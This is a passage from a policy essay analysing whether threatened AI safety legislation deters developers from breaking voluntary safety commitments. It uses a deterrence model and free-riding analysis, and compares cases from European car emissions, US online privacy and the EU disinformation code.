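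The states may even make such a law more likely. A company that faces different rules in California, New York and Illinois has a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single standard. OpenAI's wish for a national standard is consistent with this. A state law with a small fine could then lead to a more demanding federal law.

The exchange might also go badly for the public. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development for three years and a developer then broke an important promise, no state could respond with a new law during that time. Only Congress could pass one, and by mid-September the House had not voted on any of the 11 committee-approved bills. The freeze would therefore remove the threat of future state laws as well as the existing duties, and stricter audits would make up for that only if they covered the broken promise.

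According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong federal AI legislation has become much more likely since the midterms, but it would still need Trump's signature. Democrats could pass a strict bill only for him to veto it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A federal law would probably cost companies more than SB 53 does, but it is still much less certain.

### What a company could have expected in 2024 and 2025

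This federal activity in 2026 could not have influenced whether a company kept a promise in 2024 or 2025. A company's reasonable expectations changed several times during those two years.

In the summer of 2024 a strict law was a real possibility, because SB 1047 had passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1 and needed only the approval of the Assembly and the governor. A careful company would have prepared for a release ban and fines in the tens of millions of dollars, but also allowed for a good chance of a veto.

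The veto changed this. From October 2024 until the following summer, a company could expect California to try again, because Newsom had said so and had appointed experts to advise him. SB 1047's supporters had also promised to continue. One of them, Nathan Calvin, said "we're just getting started" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener. But SB 53 did not require a safety framework until July 2025, Bores introduced the RAISE Act only in March 2025, and nobody yet knew whether Congress would block state laws altogether. The most sensible forecast was probably a disclosure law with modest fines within a year or two.

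The lapses of early 2025, from the missed Seoul deadlines in February to xAI's second missed deadline in May, all fell in this quiet period. xAI published its framework in August, when bills with fines of at least $10 million were pending in both states. We would expect this pattern if companies paid attention to the threat of legislation. But these are only a handful of events, and they have ordinary explanations, such as a rushed product launch or a small safety team. Companies had also promised to publish by February for reasons unrelated to California's legislative calendar.

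The threat looked largest between June and early September 2025. New York's legislature had passed a bill with $30 million fines, SB 53 had gained audits, and the Senate had refused to block state laws. Even then a company had good reason to discount the bills. Newsom had already vetoed one bill after lobbying by the industry, both governors still had to sign, and the company could join the lobbying itself. By the end of September, Newsom had signed California's law with a maximum fine of $1 million. New York's bill kept its $30 million fine until December, when Hochul settled for something close to California's law.

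## Can a late cost shared by all deter one firm?

A developer considering breaking a safety promise has to weigh an immediate gain against a law that may come in a year or two and would also cover its rivals. For the largest developers, the gain will usually be bigger, so the fourth premise fails for them in most cases. The main reason, far more than the delay, is that one company's breach hardly changes the chance of a law, which legislators may pass even if that company keeps its word.

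### The condition for deterrence

Suppose a company decides whether to break its promise purely on money. Some managers would keep the promise because they think it is right, but then the threat of a law isn't what stops them from breaking it. Let G be the company's gain from breaking the promise, such as extra revenue from an early release and the money saved by skipping a test, minus any immediate losses if customers or staff object.

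C is everything a new law would cost the company, and B is the value of any benefit the company gets from the law, for example because its rivals have to spend more than it does. The company's net loss is C − B. If B is larger than C, the company would welcome the law, so the prospect of one cannot deter it.

The company should count only the part of this loss that depends on its own choice. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of passing if the company keeps its promise and a 65% chance if it doesn't. The breach adds five percentage points, so its marginal effect, Δq, is 0.05, and its expected cost is Δq × (C − B).

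That cost arrives T years from now. A company that can earn a return of r a year on its money needs less than a dollar today to cover a dollar of later cost, so it divides the expected cost by (1 + r)^T. The threat of a law therefore deters the breach only if

**G < Δq × (C − B) / (1 + r)^T**

Criminologists usually analyze a punishment's deterrent effect in terms of its certainty, speed and severity. Severity corresponds to C − B, and speed to T. Certainty is less straightforward, because a law that is certain to pass whatever the company does has no deterrent effect. Similarly, the threat of prison doesn't deter people from stealing if they will be imprisoned whether or not they steal.

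A breach can also make a law harsher without making it more likely. The company should then add the extra cost of the harsher law, multiplied by the law's probability and discounted in the same way. This addition matters most when a law is already likely.

### An early release

Suppose a hypothetical law would cost a company $50 million and bring it no benefit. Suppose also that breaking a promise raises the chance of the law passing by 5 percentage points, the law is two years away, and the company discounts future costs at 15% a year. The expected cost of breaking the promise is 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million. Dividing by 1.15² gives about $1.9 million in today's money.

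The company can release a model a week early by skipping a test it promised to run. It takes in $10 billion a quarter (roughly what OpenAI reportedly took in during the third quarter of 2026), or about $769 million a week. If the early release adds 1% to one week's revenue, the company takes in an extra $7.7 million. That is four times the expected cost, so it breaks its promise. Even if only a quarter of the extra revenue were profit, the company would still come out slightly ahead.

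These assumptions are generous to the argument that codification deters broken promises. A cost of $50 million is far above published estimates of what compliance would cost. At $1.1 million, roughly the top estimate for a year under New York's original bill, the expected cost of the breach would be about $42,000. The assumption that one breach makes a law five percentage points more likely also looks high. At that rate, the four lapses of early 2025 would have made a law 20 points more likely, and nothing in the legislative record suggests such a large effect.

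The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the gain at $7.7 million.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of the breach | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.9 million | No |
| The law takes effect at once | $2.5 million | No |
| The law also benefits the company by $25 million | $0.9 million | No |
| The law costs $250 million | $9.5 million | Yes |
| The breach adds 25 percentage points | $9.5 million | Yes |
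| The breach makes a law certain that would otherwise never pass | $37.8 million | Yes |

The threat of a law starts to deter the company once C exceeds about $200 million or Δq exceeds about 0.2. Speeding up the law barely adds to deterrence. If the breach alone decided whether there would be a $50 million law, the threat would deter the company even if the law were 13 years away. Delay could matter more to a company that believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry, because it would care much less about later costs. But the actual delay was often short. For example, California's SB 53 took effect less than a year after the missed Seoul deadline of February 2025.

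Δq is also limited by how likely the law already is to pass. If the chance is 80%, a breach can add at most 20 points, which is too little to deter the company in this example. If the law is certain to pass, the company has a reason to keep its promise only if a breach would make the law harsher and cost the company more than about $10 million extra. Legislators made SB 53 stricter in one respect by adding a duty for companies to follow their own frameworks, but they cut the maximum fine the same summer.

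Deterrence also depends on the company's size. A developer with a tenth of the revenue would gain only $0.77 million from the same early week, so a threat worth $1.9 million would deter it. The break-even point in the example is revenue of about $2.5 billion a quarter. Smaller developers may be harder to deter than this suggests, because their breaches may attract less attention in the legislature, which would lower Δq, and a newcomer may gain proportionally more from being early. Still, the threat is weakest against the companies with the most revenue at stake, including several whose models worry legislators most.

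### Six companies with the same choice

Suppose six identical developers have made the same promise and the law would cost each of them $50 million. One company's breach adds $1.9 million to each company's expected costs, including its own. The industry loses $11.3 million in total, more than the $7.7 million the company gains from the breach, but that company bears only a sixth of the loss.

Each of the other five can reason the same way. A company is $5.8 million better off if it breaks its promise, whatever its rivals do. If all six do so and each breach adds five percentage points to the chance of a law, every company gains $7.7 million and bears an expected cost of $11.3 million. Each ends up $3.6 million worse off than if they had all kept their promises.

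Economists call this free-riding: a company benefits from other companies' restraint, here through a lower risk of regulation, without restraining itself. The problem arises when G lies between one company's expected cost from a breach and the whole industry's. If G is below that range, the threat deters each company individually. If G is above it, even the industry as a whole gains from the breach, so the companies would have no reason to restrain one another.

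As the example shows, a law's total cost to an industry is a misleading measure of how much it deters each company. A law that costs the industry $300 million may give each company an incentive worth less than $2 million.

### When a threat of regulation works

Economists have studied regulatory threats mostly for pollution, where governments often let an industry reduce its emissions voluntarily and threaten a law or tax if it fails. Segerson (2018) reviews this research in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* and notes that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best when the regulatory threat is strong. In the models, other conditions must also hold.

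*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a single polluting firm that can agree on a level of clean-up, with some probability of legislation if they do not. In this simplest case, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and the firm generally agrees to clean up more when legislation is more likely. With several firms, free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

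In this setting, the agreement replaces the law, so a firm that agrees is certain to avoid it. Nobody offered AI developers that bargain, and a company that kept every White House commitment could still expect a law. In the condition above, Δq is therefore the full probability of legislation for Segerson and Miceli's firm, but for an AI developer it is only the amount by which the developer's own conduct changes that probability.

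A firm also needs a reason to keep its promise after signing. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumes that no court can enforce a polluter's promise, which is also true of most AI promises. If the polluter breaks it, the regulator asks the legislature for a compulsory limit, which takes effect only in a later period. The polluter therefore keeps its word only if doing so costs no more than the discounted cost of the law and of lobbying over it. With a 15% annual discount rate and a two-year delay, keeping the promise must cost no more than about 76% of the undiscounted total.

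The polluter will therefore sign any promise. It will keep one that is cheap to carry out, but even signing one it doesn't intend to keep can delay the law for a while. There is no evidence that AI companies signed the White House or Seoul commitments to stall. But under these conditions, a company's signature is weak evidence of what it will do, and the number of signatories is a poor measure of a pledge's strength.

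Glachant also shows that when a legislature gives in to lobbyists, it passes a weaker law, so the polluter has less to fear from breaking its promise. But a weaker law is also worse for the public, so even an unreliable promise looks better by comparison. In the published version of the model, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), Glachant finds that such promises can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily.

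The lobbying term is useful for AI because a company that fights a bill pays lobbyists and lawyers even if the governor vetoes it, and a breach that revives a bill could bring back those costs. But the costs would have to be very large to change the result of the example. Glachant's model also assumes that punishment is certain to follow a breach, and that the polluter is either a single firm or an industry that has already solved its free-riding problem. Both assumptions make deterrence easier than it is for six competing developers.

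### Why some firms hold back even when others don't

Free-riding doesn't always destroy a voluntary agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study identical firms that face a tax if the industry as a whole misses an emissions target. They begin with two firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100, and cutting its emissions costs it the square of the cut, so a cut of 2 units costs $4 and a cut of 4 units costs $16. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will otherwise tax both firms $4 a unit. The profits of Firm 1 and Firm 2, in that order, are:

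| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 takes part** | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| **Firm 1 does not** | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If Firm 2 takes part, Firm 1 does better by staying out and earning $100. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better by making the whole cut itself, which leaves it with $84 instead of the $64 it would have after the tax. In the stable result, only one firm makes the cut. The industry meets its target, but at a higher total cost than if the firms had shared the cut.

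The same happens with more firms. With five firms and a target of 40 units, two would cut 5 units each and earn $75, while the other three would carry on as before and earn $100. Neither of the two can leave without triggering the tax for everyone, because the one left couldn't profitably make the whole cut alone. Dawson and Segerson prove that such a stable group always exists and is always the smallest that can profitably meet the target, so each member stays to avoid triggering the tax.

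In some versions of the example, it is also stable for no firm to take part. No firm wants to start alone, so the regulator imposes the tax. All the firms would do at least as well as under the tax if enough of them took part. Dawson and Segerson therefore think that enough firms might be expected to take part, but this depends on what each firm believes about the others.

A careful AI developer can't make up for a rival's skipped test the way one of these polluters can make up for another's emissions by cutting more of its own. Extra tests on the careful developer's model don't show whether the rival's model is dangerous. So if legislators are worried about the most dangerous model, good conduct by four companies can't substitute for good conduct by the other two.

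A legislature could still credibly announce that it would pass the $50 million law after the third breach by any of the six developers. Two companies could then break their promises without triggering the law. After that, each of the remaining four would keep its word, because its own breach would bring the law, at an expected cost of $37.8 million. But if a company expected three others to break their promises anyway, it would break its own too, and all six might do so.

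In Dawson and Segerson's model, firms know the exact target and what will happen if they miss it. AI developers in 2025 did not know how many lapses California's legislators would tolerate, or whether good conduct would prevent a law. The legislators never said what would trigger one, and such an announcement would hardly have been credible, because a legislature cannot force its successors or a governor to approve a future bill.

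### The cost of organising

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, ask how much an industry must clean up to keep consumers from lobbying for regulation. In their model, identical firms first choose how much to clean up. Consumers see the result and decide whether stricter rules are worth the cost of organising and lobbying for them. If consumers lobby, they and the firms compete to influence the law.

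When organising is very expensive for consumers, the firms do nothing, because consumers won't lobby anyway. At lower costs, the firms clean up just enough to keep consumers from lobbying, and they have to do more as organising gets cheaper. But if organising becomes too cheap, preventing lobbying may cost the firms more than fighting it, so they may stop trying to prevent it. A stronger threat therefore encourages voluntary action only up to a point.

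That point may have passed in California by the summer of 2025. The groups behind SB 53 had already done much of the work of organising, partly during the fight over SB 1047, so they would probably have kept campaigning even if a company had published its late model card on time. A company that understood this would have seen lobbying against the bill as a better use of its resources than keeping a promise in the hope of avoiding legislation.

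Maxwell and colleagues also model firms that act without coordinating. Each firm then prefers to leave the clean-up to the others, so the industry can prevent regulation in fewer circumstances. It can still do so when the required effort is small enough, because each firm knows that the effort would fail without its contribution. Dawson and Segerson's model has the same mechanism.

These results are hard to transfer to AI because they assume that the firms' voluntary clean-up is binding, for example through changes built into their production process. A factory that installs a new filter will probably still have it after the legislative session, but an AI developer that publishes a framework to calm legislators can rewrite it the following year, even under SB 53. Legislators who foresee this have less reason to drop a bill in return for promises.

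### Does one company's breach damage the others' reputation?

One company's breach might also lead legislators to distrust AI companies in general and regulate all of them more strictly. A company might therefore keep its word to protect the reputation it shares with its rivals. Tirole (1993) shows in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* when a shared reputation gives individuals a reason to behave well.

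In Tirole's model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it benefits them. Collective reputation matters only because the people they deal with see part of each person's record. If they saw all of it, they could judge each person separately without considering the group, and cheating would have no personal consequences if they saw none. Those who would cheat for their own benefit behave well only because someone may notice their own conduct.

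This fits AI promises only partly. When Google published a model card three weeks late, anyone could see that Google was responsible. California's legislators could also tell which developers were careful, but a statute can hardly single out one company.

The model fits hidden breaches better. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company ran every internal test or guarded its model weights as promised. If an employee reveals that one developer did not, legislators may reasonably wonder whether the others broke their promises too. But the free-rider problem remains, because only that developer gains from its breach while all of them come under suspicion.

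Tirole shows that a brief temptation to cheat can leave a group corrupt long after the original offenders have left. Suppose the gain from cheating rises for a short time and many members give in. They now have tarnished records and less to lose, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but others suspect them anyway, so they gain little from honesty and start cheating too.

A rush to release models could be such a temptation for an AI company. If legislators concluded from it that no developer could be trusted, a law would become very likely whatever any single developer did next. Δq would then fall towards zero for every developer, including a new company that had never broken a promise. Past breaches may therefore weaken the deterrent against later ones, contrary to the idea that companies learn from the laws their predecessors provoked.

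### The best case for deterrence

The threat of a law is stronger when an industry has few companies, because each accounts for a larger share of whatever provokes legislators, but at the costs in the example, having few companies is not enough to deter them. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers only five to eight frontier AI companies. Suppose that breaking every promise in the industry would make a law 30 percentage points more likely. One of six companies would then account for 5 points and one of two for 15, and in both cases the company's expected cost would be less than its $7.7 million gain from breaking its promises. A single company that accounted for all 30 points would face an expected cost of $11.3 million and keep its word.

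An undecided governor may sign a bill if a single company's broken promise causes a scandal that week. A company that knows this has a strong reason to keep its promises until the governor decides. This deterrent would be strongest in the weeks when the bill is on the governor's desk and would largely disappear afterwards, because a breach cannot make an already enacted law more likely.

A breach that led to a disaster would also greatly raise the chance of a law, but the company has to weigh that effect before it knows whether a disaster will happen. If skipping a test has a one in a hundred chance of causing an accident, and the accident would raise the chance of a law from 50% to 100%, Δq is only 0.005. Lawsuits and lost customers would probably deter the company more than the law would, and they fall mainly on the company responsible.

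Whether the threat deters a company depends largely on how severe the law would be. A ban on releasing unsafe models, as in the vetoed SB 1047, could cost far more than paperwork. If releasing a model a month later cost the company in the example 1% of that month's revenue, six delays would cost it $200 million, about where the threat begins to deter. However, the law would also delay its rivals, so the company would lose fewer customers to them, and the law would have to be even harsher to deter it. The company would also take the threat less seriously because governors and legislators have repeatedly removed such provisions.

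A shared cost is more likely to deter a firm if the choice repeats. Suppose the six developers face the same choice every year, with a new promise and a new possible law each time. They all keep their promises until one of them breaks one, and from the following year on they all break theirs. A company that breaks its promise gains $5.8 million at once but then loses $3.6 million every year compared with continued cooperation. At a discount rate of 15%, those future losses are worth about $24 million today, so the company is better off keeping its promise.

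The threat of retaliation can deter companies from breaking a promise only if they notice each other's breaches, expect to deal with each other many times and believe that the others will retaliate. Retaliation is also undesirable because it means more developers skip their safety tests. The threat of legislation can't be renewed indefinitely either. Once a legislature has turned a promise into law, the only threat left is a further law, which may matter less to the companies or may already be on its way.

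### Could developers discipline one another?

A shared penalty can still deter an individual if the rest of the group can stop that individual. Families, army units and surgical teams have all faced such penalties, which are meant to make members police one another. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski and Han, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Daryl Levinson's 2003 defence of the practice: group members may deserve no blame but "are in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals".

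AI developers are well placed to do some of this because their engineers understand what a missing evaluation means, they hire from one another, and they know how long a serious test takes. In the six-company example, one company's breach costs the other five a total of $9.5 million and gains that company $5.8 million after subtracting its own share of the expected cost. The five could therefore pay it to keep its promise and still be better off. A penalty from them of just over $5.8 million would have the same effect.

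But policing also has a free-rider problem. Each of the five would save only $1.9 million by preventing the breach, and each would prefer that the others pay for the investigation and the dispute. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) point out in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* that voluntary agreements have to be enforced too, and examine what happens when the members bear the cost. A rival may also find it easier to skip the same test and catch up than to punish the breach.

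Experimental evidence gives little support to the idea that shared penalties lead group members to police one another well. Chapkovski and Han put people into groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, every participant received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project. A computer checked each group with a probability of one in three. Under individual sanctions, anyone who had contributed 10 tokens or fewer lost 7. Under collective sanctions, all three lost earnings if even one had contributed too little. In half the treatments, participants could then punish one another.

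Collective sanctions did not increase cooperation overall. When participants could punish one another, they cooperated less under collective sanctions than under individual ones, even though the argument that they would police one another should be strongest there. A large majority considered collective sanctions unfair. However, people caught by the check tended to contribute more in the next round under collective sanctions, and less under individual ones.

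The experiment is only a rough guide to how companies behave. The participants played for small sums and did not know which group member was which, whereas AI developers know their rivals and employ people to watch them. The computer also identified low contributors perfectly and at no cost, which removed one of the main reasons for using collective sanctions, that group members have inside knowledge. Still, the experiment suggests that innocent members may blame the authority that punished them instead of turning on the guilty member. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats (2023)*, a law review article on the economics of collective punishment, argues that the small literature in favour of shared liability mostly ignores such drawbacks and side effects.

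Some industries try to police themselves to avoid regulation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes this as a potentially powerful strategy if the industry can show legislators that it can control its members. AI developers would need a body that could investigate a member, rule that it had broken a promise and penalize it.

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry body in July 2023, days after making their promises at the White House, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research, develops good practice and helps its members share information about threats. This work could make a lapse easier to recognise, but nothing public suggests that the Forum can fine a member or order it to delay a model. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without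 a model card, the Forum announced no penalty.

Expulsion would be an awkward punishment anyway. It would embarrass a company, but it would also cut a careless developer off from warnings about dangerous capabilities and security flaws, which even its rivals should want it to receive. Expulsion also cannot deter a company outside the Forum. xAI, which missed two deadlines for its safety framework, was not among those six members.

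Individual companies may have more influence than the Forum. Microsoft has supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, and Amazon and Google have supplied much of Anthropic's. A supplier could write a developer's safety promises into its contract and charge the developer for a breach. But the supplier would risk its own revenue, and one that also sells AI models could use the clause to hold back a competitor.

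Competition law limits what developers can do together. Maxwell and colleagues note that US antitrust law bans agreements to restrict sales or raise prices, but believe it allows companies to cooperate on reducing pollution. They recommend allowing such cooperation because it makes voluntary action more likely. An agreement to publish test results looks similar to cooperation on pollution. An agreement to delay new models, or to stop doing business with a developer that releases one too early, is closer to restricting sales, and careful lawyers would probably want assurance from the government first.

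The pacing agreement that Wiener and other legislators proposed in September 2026 could solve part of the problem, because independent verification would make breaches visible to the other signatories. It would still need a penalty for the company responsible. One option is for each signatory to pay a deposit to an independent body and lose it soon after a verified breach. In the example, a deposit of $8 million would deter the early release without any threat of a law. A company that intended to keep its promise would lose little by paying the deposit, while one that signed only to postpone legislation and meant to break its promise would stand to lose the full amount.

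## What other industries did when regulation threatened

The AI safety laws are too new to show how companies behave over a decade of promises, threats and rules, but other industries have longer records. European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from new cars, missed their target ten years later and then faced a binding law with heavy fines. They had known from the start that they risked such a law, but the threat did little to hold individual companies to the promise. Official emissions fell much faster once each company had its own target.

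### The carmakers' promise

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, 25% less than in 1995. The members included BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009.

The commitment by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, is much more like a bargain than the AI promises are. It is printed in the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998). ACEA assumed that its commitment would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption, as long as it kept its word. The Commission, the EU's executive, replied that it would consider binding legislation if ACEA did not. The threat was believable because the European Parliament objected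 in principle to a voluntary agreement and had already asked for legal limits.

The promise was also easy to check, because every new model goes through an official emissions test and governments record how many of each are sold. But the target applied to the industry as a whole, and no member had a figure of its own. Members agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute. The Commission's official reports would leave out individual companies' results, supposedly to avoid distorting competition.

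### Ten years of slow progress

The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the average for ACEA's members in each year:

| Year | Grams of CO2 per km | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | |
| 2001 | 167.0 | −2.2 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | −2.6 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | −1.9 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | −1.8 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | −0.7 |
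| 2006 | 159.7 | −0.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | −2.7 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | −4.7 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | −7.2 |

ACEA named 165 to 170 grams as a reasonable range for 2003 and reached it in 2000, according to a summary published by the European Parliament. But this interim goal required less than half of the total cut. From 2000 to 2008, the members needed to cut another 29.2 grams but cut only 16.9, so they finished 12.3 grams above the target. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers came within three grams of their target in 2009, helped by a recession that changed what people bought.

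Progress was slowest in 2005 and 2006, when the deadline was close and the Commission was repeating its threat. Günter Verheugen, the commissioner for industry, called the situation "not satisfactory" and warned that the Commission would not hesitate to use the stick instead of the carrot, according to DW's *EU Warns Carmakers Over Exhaust Emissions*. A new engine takes years to develop, so a company that had fallen behind probably could no longer meet the deadline, even if it took the threat seriously.

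In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose a law. The campaign group T&E (the European Federation for Transport and Environment) wrote in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that recognition of the failure was "the inspiration for the legally binding targets that followed". The law's preamble is milder, mentioning progress towards 140 grams and explaining that the EU would miss its more ambitious goal of 120 grams without further measures. Even so, the shortfall contributed to this law far more clearly than broken AI promises did to SB 53, because the Commission had said in 1998 what would make it legislate.

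### Did the threat hold any single carmaker to the target?

Since the official reports named no companies, T&E bought sales and emissions data and published the results itself in *How Clean is Your Car Brand?* (2006). It covered the twenty brands that each sold more than 150,000 cars in 2005. These are seven of them:

| Brand | 1997 average (g/km) | 2005 average (g/km) | Share of the necessary progress |
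|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat | 169 | 139 | 140% |
| Renault | 173 | 149 | 100% |
| Ford | 180 | 151 | 95% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 223 | 185 | 59% |
| Volkswagen | 170 | 159 | 48% |
| BMW | 216 | 192 | 40% |
| Nissan | 177 | 172 | 20% |

The last column compares each brand's cut with the cut it needed by 2005 to be on course for 140 grams. Only Fiat, Citroën and Renault were on course, and seven brands had made less than half the cut they needed.

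This measure puts companies that sell heavy cars at a disadvantage, because the agreement never required each brand to reach 140 grams. Mercedes-Benz cut its average emissions by 17%, almost as much as Fiat's 18%. Renault and Volkswagen are fairer to compare, because they were the two best-selling brands, competed directly and started only three grams apart. Renault cut its emissions more than twice as much as Volkswagen. Both faced the same threat of legislation, so the threat cannot explain why Renault cut more.

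Fiat got below 140 grams three years early, which makes it the best candidate for a company that kept to the target because of the threat of regulation. But it specialised in small cars, and its customers had their own reasons to want low fuel consumption. T&E's data doesn't show that Fiat would have done less without the threat. The law that followed also applied to Fiat, even though it had kept pace with the target.

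The companies that lagged behind even won a concession. The law allows heavier cars to emit more, which makes the target easier for manufacturers such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, notes that Germany lobbied for a generous weight allowance, while France and Italy wanted none. German manufacturers' average emissions had risen in 2006, as the Commission prepared to act, according to T&E. The law still cost laggards more than it cost Fiat, but less than a uniform target would have cost them.

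### What changed when the law came

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars and, from 2012, gave each manufacturer its own target. The target applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars at first and to all of them from 2015. The Commission had to publish every manufacturer's result each year. These results had been secret under the voluntary agreement.

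A manufacturer that missed its target paid a fine for every car it sold. Until 2018 this was €5 for the first gram above the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. Since 2019 every gram has cost €95. A company that missed its 2015 target by 12.3 grams, the amount by which ACEA's members together missed their 2008 target, would have paid about €929 per car, or €929 million if it sold a million cars. The fine grows with the size of the failure and the company's sales, whereas SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation however large the developer is.

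Tietge, Dornoff and Mock (2024), in *CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe*, calculate that average emissions fell by 1.9 grams per kilometre a year from 2000 to 2007. After the EU agreed on the law in 2008, they fell by 4.9 grams a year, faster than the 3.6 grams needed to reach the 2015 target of 130 grams. Manufacturers met that target in 2013, two years early. The average for 2015 was 119.6 grams (European Commission, 2016).

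After the 2015 deadline passed, average emissions rose by 0.7 grams a year until the next target took effect in 2020, when they dropped by 14 grams in a single year. Emissions were again stable in 2024, then fell by 10 grams in 2025, when stricter targets began to apply, according to the European Environment Agency, whose 2025 figures are provisional. Carmakers seem to cut emissions mainly when a deadline that carries a penalty is approaching.

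Some companies had begun cutting emissions before the law passed. T&E's *So big cars can be more fuel efficient too* reports that BMW's average fell from 184 to 170 grams in 2007. It fell by another 10% in 2008. Zemo's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009) reports that the companies furthest from their targets generally made the largest cuts that year. T&E's director, Jos Dings, argued that the financial crisis or fuel prices would have affected all companies much more equally. This is plausible, but record oil prices may also have hurt sales of heavy cars most, and several countries had just introduced car taxes based on CO2.

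In August 2008 Dings described the carmakers' CO2 cuts as "a response to the threat of legislation" (TradeArabia's *Carmakers lag EU's CO2 target, says report*). If so, threats can change what companies do before any law exists. But these companies were preparing for a law they expected whatever they did, while the argument about AI promises depends on companies keeping their promises in order to prevent a law. The carmakers had the chance to do that from 1998 to 2006, but most of them cut too little.

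### Cleaner in the laboratory than on the road

The official figures overstate what the law achieved, because they come from laboratory tests. Reynaert studied car sales from 1998 to 2011 and found that official emissions fell by 14% after the EU announced its plans. Manufacturers seemed to be improving their technology twice as fast as before. Only 30% of that extra improvement was measurable on the road, and Reynaert attributes the rest to manufacturers gaming the test. The real cut in emissions was about 5%, while the law had aimed for 18%.

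The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the following years. Emissions measured in the laboratory fell by 16% between 2009 and 2019, but emissions on the road fell by less than 7%. Manufacturers paid only about €20 million in fines for 2013 to 2019, mostly for luxury sports cars. When the target tightened in 2020, they paid almost €500 million, and the auditors estimate that special allowances in the law saved them up to €13 billion in further fines.

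The EU has since introduced a more realistic test and required new cars to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use on the road. AI developers could similarly game a safety test whose contents they know by training a model to pass it. A fine for failing the test would then make models better at passing it without necessarily making them safer.

### Online privacy in the United States

In the 1990s most American websites collected personal information, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) preferred to let the industry regulate itself. The FTC surveyed about 1,400 sites for its 1998 report *Privacy Online* and found that only 14% of commercial sites in its main sample gave any notice of how they used personal information. That summer it told Congress that new legal powers would be appropriate unless the industry made real progress by the end of the year.

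Websites responded quickly. In the FTC's survey of 2000, 88% of sites in the random sample had posted at least some information about privacy. Comparing this with the earlier survey exaggerates the change, because the 2000 sample was drawn from busier sites. Sites also faced commercial pressure as well as the threat of legislation. In 1999 IBM, then one of the largest advertisers on the web, said it would stop advertising on American sites that had no privacy policy. Only sites that failed to act would lose that revenue, and they would lose it immediately.

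But most of the new policies promised little. The FTC looked for four protections: telling visitors what a site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping the data secure. Only 20% of sites in the random sample offered all four, even in part. In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. Congress did not pass one, and in 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request in favour of enforcing existing law.

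The websites faced a public threat with a deadline, did the easiest part of what the FTC wanted, and avoided the federal law. But in 2003 California passed a law that requires commercial websites to post a privacy policy and makes it an offence to break that policy. The company still decides most of what the policy says. SB 53 treats AI safety frameworks in much the same way.

### The European code on disinformation

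In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation and promised to make political advertising more transparent, close fake accounts and help researchers. The European Commission had warned earlier that year that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. Its 2020 review found that companies applied the code unevenly and that the code lacked common measures for judging them.

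A longer code followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Companies could still choose which ones to sign up to. That year the EU also passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Twitter left the code in May 2023, a few months before those duties began to apply to it. Leaving was lawful, and the EU did not fine Twitter for it.

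On 1 July 2025 the code became a formal code of conduct under the Act. Independent auditors now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed, and regulators can consider those commitments when judging whether a platform has done enough. Some companies reduced their commitments before the change. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, and would withdraw from its fact-checking commitments.

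The prospect of legal force led companies to cut back these promises. That is sensible for a company that can choose its own commitments, because an auditor can find it in breach of any it retains. However, the Act also imposes duties that no platform can drop. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaking several of them, including the duties to maintain a usable archive of advertisements and to give researchers access to public data. The code Twitter left had also covered advertising transparency and help for researchers.

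### Two programmes in the chemical industry

Individual histories can't show what companies would have done without a promise. Economists have tried to estimate this for American chemical companies, which must report their toxic releases to the government whether or not they join a voluntary programme.

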